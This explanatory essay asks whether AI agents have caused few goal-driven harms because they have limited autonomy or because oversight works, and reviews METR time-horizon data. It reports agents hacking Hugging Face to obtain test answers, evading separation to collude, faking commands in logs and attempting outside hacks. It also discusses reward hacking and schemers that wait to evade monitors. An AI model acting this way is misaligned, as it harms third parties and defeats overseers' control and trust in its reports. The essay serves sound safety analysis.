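# Why AI agents have caused few goal-driven harms: limited autonomy or effective oversight

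## What is to be explained, and the terms needed

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, which takes many steps towards a task without a person dictating each one. A chatbot can suggest a flight, while an agent can also fill in the booking form and pay. Because agents act, they can also do damage. Safety researchers have long worried that an agent might harm somebody because the harm helps it towards a goal, against the wishes of the people running it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, traces the larger fear of machines slipping out of human control back to Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener.

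Up to mid-2026, public records contained few cases of AI agents causing goal-driven harm. People disagree about why, and the answer affects what to expect as agents work for longer and with less supervision.

### Ability and autonomy

An agent's ability is what it can do, and its autonomy is what people leave it to do alone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts independently of its user, and capability as how well it performs on benchmarks, which are standard tests. Researchers often express ability as a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need.

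An agent's autonomy can differ from its capability because developers choose how much autonomy to give it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) illustrates this with one agent that is asked, at five levels of autonomy, to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT appeared. The model and its tools stay the same, and only the user's role changes. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies the idea to company policy. It rates what an agent can do on one scale and what an organisation allows it to do on another, and the first rating informs the second but does not determine it. A highly capable agent may therefore need approval for every command, while a much less capable one runs overnight without supervision.

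Most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents*. But benchmark scores cannot show how much freedom people give an agent in practice, so assessing that requires records of use.

### What counts as goal-driven harm

Goal-driven harm is harm from an action that an agent chose as a means to a goal and that its operator had not asked for or had ruled out. The operator is the person or organisation running the agent. Four invented cases show what this definition includes and excludes.

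Suppose a man tells an agent to write to two hundred pensioners, posing as their bank, and collect their passwords, and the agent does it. The harm is deliberate, but the man planned it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, classes such cases as misuse, meaning that the user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.

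In the next case, an accountant asks an agent to delete duplicate invoices. The agent mistakes the only copies for duplicates and deletes them. Losing the invoices did not help with the task, so this is a blunder. Shah and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance, and causes a power cut.

Suppose an agent comparing hotel prices opens a web page containing a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, and the agent complies. Security specialists call this prompt injection, which Krebs on Security (2026) describes as crafted natural-language instructions that trick a system into disregarding its own safeguards. The theft serves the attacker's purpose, so it is also misuse, but by an outsider instead of the user. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan,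 2025) counts such hijackings because it defines an agent incident as any event involving the use of an agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. A tally of agent incidents under this definition will therefore be higher than a tally of goal-driven harms.

Only the last of the four cases is goal-driven harm. A manager asks an agent for a sales report by morning, but the figures are on a server the agent is not authorized to access. The agent finds a flaw in the server's software, breaks in, copies the figures and delivers the report on time. Nobody told it to break in, and no attacker had planted an instruction. Nor was the break-in an accident, since the agent did it to get the figures.

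A small change to the accountant's case shows how fine the boundary can be. Suppose the accountant had told the agent to delete nothing, but the disk was full and the agent deleted the invoices to make room for its work. The same files are gone, but the deletion is now a means to finishing the task. The two versions are distinguished by the agent's reason for acting, which outsiders seldom have the evidence to establish. Ezell and colleagues note that incident reporting draws largely on public data, which leave out an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and its browser history.

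The nearest established term, misalignment, is broader than goal-driven harm. Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned when it "knowingly" causes harm against the developer's intent. They use "knowingly" broadly, to cover any harm whose cause lies in the system or its training, including a bias that the model could not put into words. The definition excludes harm that depends on surroundings nobody told the system about, such as a joke about death made to a user who is at a funeral. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its user believes is misaligned in this sense, but it falls outside goal-driven harm because it has not taken a harmful action as a means to a goal.

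An out-of-scope action is one that goes beyond what the task or the operator allowed, whether or not it led to harm. A near miss is an out-of-scope action that could have caused harm but failed or was stopped.

### Whose goal it has to be

In the sales report example, the agent's goal was the manager's own request, pursued too far. People disagree about whether this counts as goal-driven or "rogue" behaviour, and some would reserve those terms for a system with aims of its own. The dispute became public in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to a test they were taking.

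In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue", saying, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that the word fit if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, not malicious goals of the model's own. He added that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute also objected to the word, because talk of rogue AI can hide the human decisions that made the incident possible.

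The three disagree more about terminology than about the facts. None of them attributes a separate agenda to the agents. Neither does Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which expresses much more worry. It attributes current models' behaviour to a pursuit of apparent task success, sustained by a jumble of motivations that did well in training. It finds no coherent hidden goal or intentional sabotage in that behaviour, but still says the problem would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it.

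The number of cases still depends on the reading. There seem to be almost none, even after July 2026, if the goal must be the agent's own, but there are many if pursuing an assigned task too far is enough. Developers have also changed how they classify such events. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports that Anthropic first described three of its cases as closer to operational failure, then identified two alignment failures in a revised diagnosis a month later. The definition of goal-driven harm above covers both readings because the owner of a server suffers the same break-in either way, but a case that fits only the broader reading is weak evidence that agents have goals of their own.

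### Controls, and a habit they have to contain

A permission prompt is a request that a person approve one action before the agent takes it. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. An automated check is a second model or classifier that reviews each proposed action and allows or blocks it. A monitor is a person or program that reads an agent's actions or reasoning, during the run or afterwards, to detect misbehaviour.

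Automated checks and monitors overlap, but they can differ in how much of an agent's run they cover. A monitor that covers the whole run may catch a break-in made up of many small steps that each look harmless, which a check on single actions can miss. After the Hugging Face case, OpenAI said it had added monitoring of an agent's full sequence of actions. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Stokel-Walker that such oversight should be standard, and was surprised that it had not been in place before.

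Reward hacking is getting a good score in a way that the task's designers did not intend. For instance, a programming agent that must make a set of tests pass may rewrite the tests. Machine-learning researchers knew of such shortcuts long before there were agents. Most do no damage outside the exercise, but they become harmful when they involve somebody else's computer. Mitchell traces the events of summer 2026 to reward hacking.

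### When the record was thin

The record was quiet until July 16, 2026, when Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had carried out an intrusion into its production systems from end to end. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed cases in which their own models had reached other organisations' systems. The technology writer Newport recounts these events from a sceptic's position in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the policy institute IST, stressed that nobody had specifically authorised the actions in the early cases. By late September, the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, was passing on an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, which were not necessarily harmful.

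Even before July, the thin record included some incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the AI evaluator METR, scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. It includes a fair number of cases of both. No agent in the catalogue took effective steps to disable its monitors or erase the logs. In March, Fortune (2026) wrote that examples were "pouring in" and noted that AI developers, unlike operators of critical infrastructure, had no duty to report incidents or admit outside investigators.

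Some incidents, then, were not disclosed when they happened. According to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), the research lab Transluce told the Canadian government only in late September that agents had apparently tried and failed to hack the Library and Archives Canada website on May 28 and June 9. Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to any company. In Newport's account, an OpenAI employee also acknowledged that worrying incidents had preceded the July break-in. It is unknown how many other events from the first half of 2026 remain undisclosed, so such incidents were probably less rare than they seemed at the time, which leaves less rarity to explain.

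### Three explanations

The limited-autonomy explanation is that goal-driven harm has been rare because agents fail at long tasks and people seldom leave them to run unsupervised. The prevention explanation is that agents do attempt harmful goal-driven actions, but people or technical controls stop them. The no-tendency explanation, a rival to both, is that agents seldom attempt such actions even when they are able and free to.

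Bengio and colleagues reach a similar division by asking what would have to be in place for people to lose control of AI systems altogether. They name sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that provides the access and opportunity. Agents lack capability and opportunity under the limited-autonomy explanation, and propensity under the no-tendency explanation. Prevention works partly by removing opportunity, as a sandbox does, and partly by catching attempts in progress.

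All three could be true in part, and the evidence from early 2026 did not separate them. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that when models showed such behaviours in laboratory settings, "they typically fail in basic ways or are detected". Failure supports limited autonomy and detection supports prevention, but the statement does not show how much each contributed. The same review described agents that lost track of their progress on longer tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles, so inability was a natural first guess. By July, the security researcher Joshua Saxe told Stokel-Walker that models had become powerful enough for failures in testing to affect real systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, still judged current capabilities insufficient for a loss of control, but noted that systems use their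 limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. A loss of control with no clear way back requires far more capability than one break-in, so that judgement does little to explain why break-ins were rare.

The two main explanations are also hard to separate in practice. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) observes that an agent gains autonomy only when outside direction or oversight becomes less frequent and weaker. When a company stops asking its staff to approve each action, it both gives the agent more autonomy and removes a safeguard.

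The choice between the explanations matters beyond engineering because people with opposite pictures of AI both cite the scarcity of goal-driven harms as support. Those who think of an AI system as something like a mind with aims attribute the scarcity to weakness. Fortune recalls that in 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened the philosopher Seth Lazar with blackmail and hacking, and that few people worried because it could do neither. "Now it can," the article adds. Few such harms are also what people would expect if they think of AI as an ordinary tool. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, treat AI as transformative but normal technology, and Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, maintains that the vast majority of AI systems performing at human level or above are predictable and controllable. Newport also warns against reading malice into an agent's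 written reasoning, which may be a story that the model produces after the fact from tropes in its training data. This is a fair caution about motives, but it doesn't cast doubt on the break-ins, which are recorded in server logs regardless of what the agent wrote.

Bengio and colleagues summarise two reasons people give for doubting that AI could ever escape control. One is that systems will never develop the necessary abilities, and the other is that monitoring will identify and prevent dangerous behaviour. The first can stop being true as models improve. The second depends on somebody actually monitoring the systems, which often did not happen in the test runs disclosed in summer 2026. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American.

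## What each explanation predicts as agents gain autonomy

Limited autonomy, prevention and the lack of a tendency to cause goal-driven harms can each explain why AI agents have caused few of them. These explanations predict different outcomes when the agents' skill, the number of runs or the level of human attention changes. A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates the differences.

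### A model with four factors

Suppose that

expected harms = N × a × c × (1 − s)

N is the number of runs in which an agent has an opportunity to do harm in pursuit of its task. For each such run, a is the chance that the agent makes a harmful out-of-scope attempt, c is the chance that the attempt would succeed if nobody interfered, and s is the chance that oversight stops it. In the sales report example, N counts the runs in which the figures are on a server the agent is not allowed to enter, a is how often the agent tries to break in, c is how often the break-in would work, and s is how often a person or a program would catch it in time.

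With N at one million, three quite different sets of values give the same result.

| | Limited ability | Prevention | No tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| a (chance of an attempt) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| c (chance of success if unhindered) | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| s (chance that oversight stops it) | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Attempts | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Bungled attempts | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked attempts | 0 | 99 | 0 |
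| Harms | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the agents improve so that c rises from 0.01 to 0.5 in the limited-ability case, the same 100 attempts produce 50 harms. The number of harms doesn't change in the other two cases, where c was already 1. If oversight weakens instead, from stopping 99% of attempts to stopping 90%, harms in the prevention case rise from one to ten, because the share of attempts that get through rises from 1% to 10%.

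Ten times as many runs would produce ten harms in all three cases. Growth in use alone raises the number of harms under every explanation, so a rising count doesn't favour any of them. The rate of harms per run is more informative, provided we also know how ability and oversight changed over the same period.

### What the logs would show

The three cases differ far more in their logs than in their harms. A complete log would contain about 99 bungled attempts if limited ability explains the few harms, 99 blocked attempts if prevention explains them, and a single attempt if agents have no tendency to try.

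Blocked attempts are weaker evidence that oversight prevented harm than they seem, because the log doesn't show whether they would have caused harm without it. If c were 0.01 and s were 0.99, the log would again show about 99 blocks, yet with no oversight only one of the hundred attempts would have done harm. Finding out what the blocked attempts would have done requires an experiment with the controls switched off in a safe setting.

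Real agents probably fall somewhere between the columns. With a at 0.0001, c at 0.1 and s at 0.9, a million runs again give one harm, along with 90 blocked attempts and nine bungled ones. Two mediocre barriers together work as well here as one good one, but they may weaken together. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay on modelling the risk of losing control of AI, starts from the lesson that safety is a property of a whole system, which is a reason to be cautious about changing one factor while holding the others fixed. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent more incidents like the Hugging Face attack as agents grow more capable. If c rises from 0.1 to 0.5 while s stays at 0.9, the number of harms rises from one to five. If the more capable agents also evade some controls and s drops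 to 0.6, it rises to 20.

The attempt rate a is probably not the same for all kinds of work either. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American about the summer's cases. On that reading, a depends heavily on the task and the setting. Suppose agents do a million office jobs with a at 0.000001 and a thousand hacking exercises with a at 0.1. The office jobs yield one attempt and the exercises yield a hundred. The average is about 0.0001, the same value as in the limited-ability and prevention cases, although nearly all the attempts came from the hacking exercises, which were only about one in a thousand runs. Applying that average to office work would overestimate the attempt rate there a hundredfold.

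All of this assumes that the logs are accurate, and they may not be. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and helped investigate the attack, reports that in about 7% of the transcripts examined, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. The examples looked like small tests and were fairly easy to spot, but more extensive faking might have been harder to find.

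### Weak agents, few opportunities and watchful people

In terms of the model, the limited-autonomy explanation makes two separate claims, a low c (weak agents) and a low N (few opportunities).

If only 10,000 runs offer an opportunity, with a at 0.0001, c at 1 and no oversight, there will be one attempt and one harm. The log will look exactly like that of agents with no tendency to misbehave. Only the number of opportunities distinguishes the two cases, since one attempt in 10,000 is a hundred times the rate of one in a million. Records of how people use agents therefore matter as much as records of misbehaviour.

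The two claims could also stop being true at different speeds. A developer that releases a better model raises c for every customer at about the same time. N rises as thousands of organisations loosen their habits, which they can do gradually and can reverse after a scare. Harms could therefore increase more abruptly if they have been rare because of low c than if they have been rare because of low N.

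"Rarely unsupervised" also overlaps with oversight, and up to a point the difference depends only on how runs are counted. For example, an agent might have an opportunity to cause harm in each of a million runs, with a programmer watching 99% of them and blocking every harmful action in those runs. An analyst who counts only the unwatched runs will set N to 10,000 and s to zero, and conclude that agents had little autonomy. Another who counts every run will set N to a million and s to 0.99, and conclude that oversight worked. If a is 0.0001 and c is 1, both analysts will calculate one harm from the same facts.

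The programmer prevents break-ins in two ways. Sometimes she refuses when the agent proposes a command to get into the locked server. Other times she asks a colleague for the file as soon as the agent gets stuck, so a break-in never comes up. The log shows the refusal but usually not the help. If she walks away, expected harms rise to about 100 in either case, so a manager deciding whether to leave the agent alone can ignore the difference. But it matters to a manager who wants to replace her with an automated check, because the check can refuse the command but will not get the file.

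### How much a quiet record proves

When n independent runs have produced no harm, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the harm rate at about 3/n per run. If the true rate is p, the chance of n runs without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−np). That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so a harmless record would be less than 5% likely at any rate above about 3/n. A million harmless runs therefore suggest a rate below three in a million.

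The bound applies to the harm rate, a × c × (1 − s), not to a alone. If c is 0.01 and nobody is watching, a harm rate of up to three per million runs is consistent with up to 300 attempts per million runs. If c then rose to 0.5 and the attempt rate stayed the same, the agents could cause up to 150 harms per million runs, fifty times the original bound. The rule assumes that the next run resembles the earlier ones, and a new model or a looser permission setting breaks that assumption.

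It also assumes that trials are independent. A thousand copies of one model facing the same flawed test are closer to one trial than to a thousand, because whatever leads one copy to misbehave will probably lead the others to do the same. The copies may also cooperate. Cotra found that 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had worked out how to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the Hugging Face attack.

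A third assumption is that someone would have noticed any harm that occurred. If only half of all harms come to light, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n, and if only one in ten does, it rises to 30/n. Several of the incidents of early 2026 surfaced only months later, so the lack of public reports during that period supports a looser bound than 3/n.

### What the tool-like and mind-like camps expect

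Those who treat AI as a tool and those who see it as something closer to a mind with aims disagree about which of the four factors people can rely on. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which takes the tool view, accepts that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, and its case does not depend on agents staying weak. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Cotra, Narayanan went further, saying that people should assume every model can escape and copy itself, and that safety should not depend on this being hard.

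Their case rests mostly on N and s. They argue that organisations will not give a system consequential work until it has proved reliable on less critical work, so N grows only for agents that have already shown a low value of a. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, it would be shut down immediately and redesigned. They also expect market pressure to help, since a poorly controlled agent makes too many errors to be worth deploying. Their example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did better than the more aggressive Cruise.

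The essay doubts that having a person approve every action would work, because this removes most of the benefit of automation. Reviewers would end up approving actions without checking them, or a less careful competitor would win. The essay favours controls such as monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system automatically, and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. It makes one forecast of low c, which is that agents trained by trial and error to maximise a single score over a long period would, in open-ended settings, be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous".

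The best-known statement of the mind-like view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They hold that training gives a system preferences that nobody chose or can predict, and that in a mature system these are almost certain to conflict with human ones. Good behaviour in current models reassures them little, because developers trained the models repeatedly until they behaved that way. They divide the future into a "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and an "after", when any such attempt would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only in the "before" period, but the ideas have to work on the first try in the "after" period. In terms of the model, a is high for a powerful system, c approaches 1 and s approaches 0, all at about the same time.

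This is a forecast about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and it leaves the next few years fairly open. A review in Lawfare lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions the book does not settle. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a direct reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, gives more attention to the nearer future. It disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment (making systems actually want what their developers intend). If the reply is right, N will grow quickly and s will not compensate for a high value of a.

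Cotra worries that N may grow mostly inside AI companies, which may apply their systems almost entirely to their own research, so that outsiders see few consequences until late. Narayanan expected gradual effects on the rest of the world whatever happened inside the companies, but agreed on evidence that would count against this. Narayanan's views would change substantially if internal records showed companies deferring to AI systems across broad domains, with systems handling procurement and moving significant sums, or if cybersecurity shifted in attackers' favour as capabilities rose. Narayanan did not see such a shift in 2025.

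By September 2026 the assessment of that last point had changed. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote that it was plausible that more capable agents would upset the balance between attack and defence, and that urgent action was warranted. They acknowledged that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to risks that arise while developers are still building and testing a model, and had underestimated how fast skills could improve in a single domain such as hacking.

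The second of these admissions weakens the paperclip example most. The argument was that a badly behaved system would fail an early test and go no further. In July the agents misbehaved in the test, and the test environment did not contain them. Testing an agent before giving it more freedom protects outsiders only if the agent can do little harm during the test.

Kapoor and Narayanan still think that money spent on control will do more good than money spent on alignment. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace, but only with adequate investment, so companies have to keep paying for it.

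### Whether a capable schemer would wait

The hardest possibility to test is a schemer, an AI system that hides aims its developers would reject and behaves well until it can act on them. If an attempt fails, the developers will retrain or delete the system, so a schemer that understands its position has reason to hold back until it is likely to succeed. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, summarizes this argument as "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." If a schemer's chance of getting away with something, c × (1 − s), is 0.1 today and it expects that to reach 0.6 later, it waits. In the four-factor model, a would then stay near zero while c rose, and would jump once the odds were good enough.

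However, a model whose developer plans to replace it within months may not last until its odds improve. If it estimates only a one in ten chance of lasting that long with its aims unchanged, waiting is worth 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06, which is less than the 0.1 for acting now. Even a scheming model that calculates perfectly would therefore wait only under some conditions.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who work at the AI company Mechanize, object to this whole style of argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They point out that millions of people use AI every day, often giving it new tools, and rarely if ever catch it plotting against humanity. If good behaviour is compatible with hidden hostility, they argue, so is any other behaviour. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.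 They also argue that a theory cannot be falsified if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and none about the systems that come before it.

An absence of visible attempts at harm neither supports nor refutes the idea that a model is scheming patiently. Suppose somebody starts out 80% confident that a model is harmless, with a 15% chance that it is a clumsy schemer that would make about ten visible attempts in a million runs, and a 5% chance that it is a flawless schemer that would make none. After a million runs with no visible attempts, the clumsy schemer is all but ruled out, because the chance of it making none is about one in 22,000. The probability that the model is harmless rises to about 94% and the probability that it is a flawless schemer rises to about 6%, so the odds between those two are still sixteen to one.

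The history of earlier models can shift those odds. AI systems improve in steps, so imperfect schemers should come before flawless ones, and imperfect schemers will sometimes misjudge their chances and get caught. Barnett and colleagues make a similar argument by comparing AI systems to Microsoft, which nobody could simply switch off but which also cannot take over the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle range, where people will be able to observe problems and correct them. Narayanan also expects progress to be continuous enough to give warning, partly because people can choose to measure it. Narayanan told Cotra that without some observable sign along the way, the case for costly precautions has the same structure as the case for preparing for aliens who might land tomorrow.

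Yudkowsky and Soares largely accept that clumsy attempts come first. Their online companion lists several that had already happened by August 2025, including models that tried to escape their servers in laboratory settings. But they doubt that anybody will learn from them. After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA's engineers could trace the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line, but an AI company whose model misbehaves retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out why it occurred. Barnett and colleagues regard the same retraining as the ordinary way technologies become safe, since models grew far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as OpenAI found and patched problems.

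Both accounts predict that visible attempts will fall after a round of retraining, so a fall would not show which account is right. A better test would measure misbehaviour that the developers had not trained against. If that also fell, the retraining had probably lowered a in general. If only the known bad behaviours disappeared, the models might have learned which actions draw attention.

The events of 2026 contradicted one forecast on the book's companion page, that when AI systems tried a little harder to escape, "it won't be news". It was news all summer, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the public reaction as fierce even though the harms were fairly small. They also count the fact that the agents hid their traces poorly as support for continuity, because the problem became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm. Cotra calls the same attack a major warning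 shot and adds that it might be the last.

### The predictions side by side

In the table below, supervision means people watching or approving what an agent does, and safeguards are technical controls outside the model, such as sandboxes and automated checks. Some tests also remove a model's trained refusals, which directly raises *a*. More attempts in such a test would therefore not show that the public version has the same tendency.

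Severity needs its own column because the model counts a nuisance and a disaster equally. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* provides a rough scale with five warning levels. Level 0 means no signs of lost control anywhere, level 1 means signs only in research or controlled evaluations, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in production. The Hugging Face attack fits the scale awkwardly because it began in an evaluation and ended in another company's production systems.

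| What changes | Explanation | Attempts | Blocks | Harms | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability rises | Limited ability | Steady | Few | Rise steeply | Rises |
| Ability rises | Few opportunities | Steady | Few | Steady until people grant more freedom | May rise |
| Ability rises | Prevention | Steady | Steady, then fall if agents outgrow the controls | Steady, then rise | Rises for whatever gets through |
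| Ability rises | No tendency | Very rare | Very rare | Steady | A rare harm may be worse |
| Ability rises | Patient schemer | Near zero, then a jump | Few | Near zero, then a jump | Very high |
| Supervision falls | Limited ability | Rise with opportunities | Few | Rise, though most attempts still fail | Mostly low |
| Supervision falls | Few opportunities | Rise with opportunities | Few | Rise in proportion | Depends on access |
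| Supervision falls | Prevention | Steady | Fall | Rise | Rises, as nobody interrupts |
| Supervision falls | No tendency | Very rare | Very rare | Little change | Little change |
| Supervision falls | Patient schemer | Jump if it now expects to succeed | Few | Jump with attempts | Very high |
| Safeguards removed | Limited ability | Steady | Few to lose | Little change | Mostly low |
| Safeguards removed | Few opportunities | Rise if the safeguards had limited access | Few | Rise with attempts | Depends on access |
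| Safeguards removed | Prevention | Steady | Fall towards zero | Rise steeply | Rises |
| Safeguards removed | No tendency | Very rare | None | Little change | Little change |
| Safeguards removed | Patient schemer | Near zero if it suspects a test | None | Near zero in the test | Unknown until it acts |

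## Tests of how long a task agents can complete

The limited-autonomy explanation rests partly on the testable claim that agents fail at long tasks. In the four-factor model, this claim is about c, the chance that a harmful attempt would succeed if nobody interfered. Most of the evidence concerns legitimate work, especially programming, and the best-known measurements are METR's time horizons.

### METR's method

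Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in a METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They first timed people with relevant expertise on tasks from two existing collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and on 66 shorter tasks of their own. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.

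METR then gives the same tasks to a model equipped with tools, with six separate runs per task, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer. To describe the decline, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line, to success against the logarithm of human time:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80%, which is h × 2^(−1.39/β).

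For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) noted that the 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous best models. GPT-5's odds of success therefore fell from four to one to one to one over almost two and a half doublings of task length. This implies a β of about 0.56, meaning that each doubling multiplied the odds by about 0.57.

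The human times come from professionals with about five years' experience on average, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These professionals get the same instructions as the agents and know nothing else about the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

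### A horizon is not a running time

According to METR, the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent spends on it, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours, as people often assume. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. An agent that worked five times as fast as a person would finish a task that takes a person 27 hours in under five and a half hours.

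An agent with a short time horizon can also run for days. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. A typical long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. An agent answering customers' emails might run for a month without facing a task that would take a person more than ten minutes. It would still have a month of opportunities to do something out of scope, so a short horizon does not guarantee that an agent has few such opportunities.

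### The trend from 2025 to the end of 2026

In March 2025 the best model METR had tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of a little under an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The table lists later results.

| Measured | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A little under an hour |
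| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on a newer set of tasks | Up to 27 hours |

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the paper's co-authors, uses the December figure as its example. By then the method was running short of difficult tasks. METR (2026) explained in a progress report that most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less. It therefore published a revision with a larger set of tasks in January 2026. On the revised figures, horizons had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023. The slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, and the faster one by nearly seven.

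The larger task set soon became too small for the newest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, warned against taking the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, because the set had few very long tasks and METR had often guessed their human times instead of measuring them. The estimate's interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, covers both a model that usually fails at a day's work and one that usually finishes a week's. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to make because timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work.

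METR's next revision added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* to estimate that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

A rate fitted to many models is a better guide to the pace than any two rows of the table. The rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November is little more than one doubling in nine months, which seems to contradict the fitted rate, but the two figures come from different task sets and the February estimate was very uncertain. If the true February value was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the rise to 27 amounts to a doubling every 3.8 months.

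Cotra's forecasts show how hard the trend was to predict at the start of the year. In January, Cotra's median guess for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, which already looked "much too conservative" after the Opus 4.6 result in March. METR's November figure, measured on different tasks, is close to the January guess.

Two reanalyses from autumn 2026 suggest that time horizons are rising but that their exact lengths are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves changed much more. If METR's testers were systematically fast or slow by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR also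 leaves out people who failed a task. Counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that some experts fail is harder than the successful times suggest.

The other reanalysis, Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), suggests that some doublings require less improvement than others. Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that it hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Some of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024, when leading models were passing through the two-to-30-minute range, may have required little improvement in ability. This does not apply to the growth since mid-2025,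 which took place above that range.

### From even odds to high reliability

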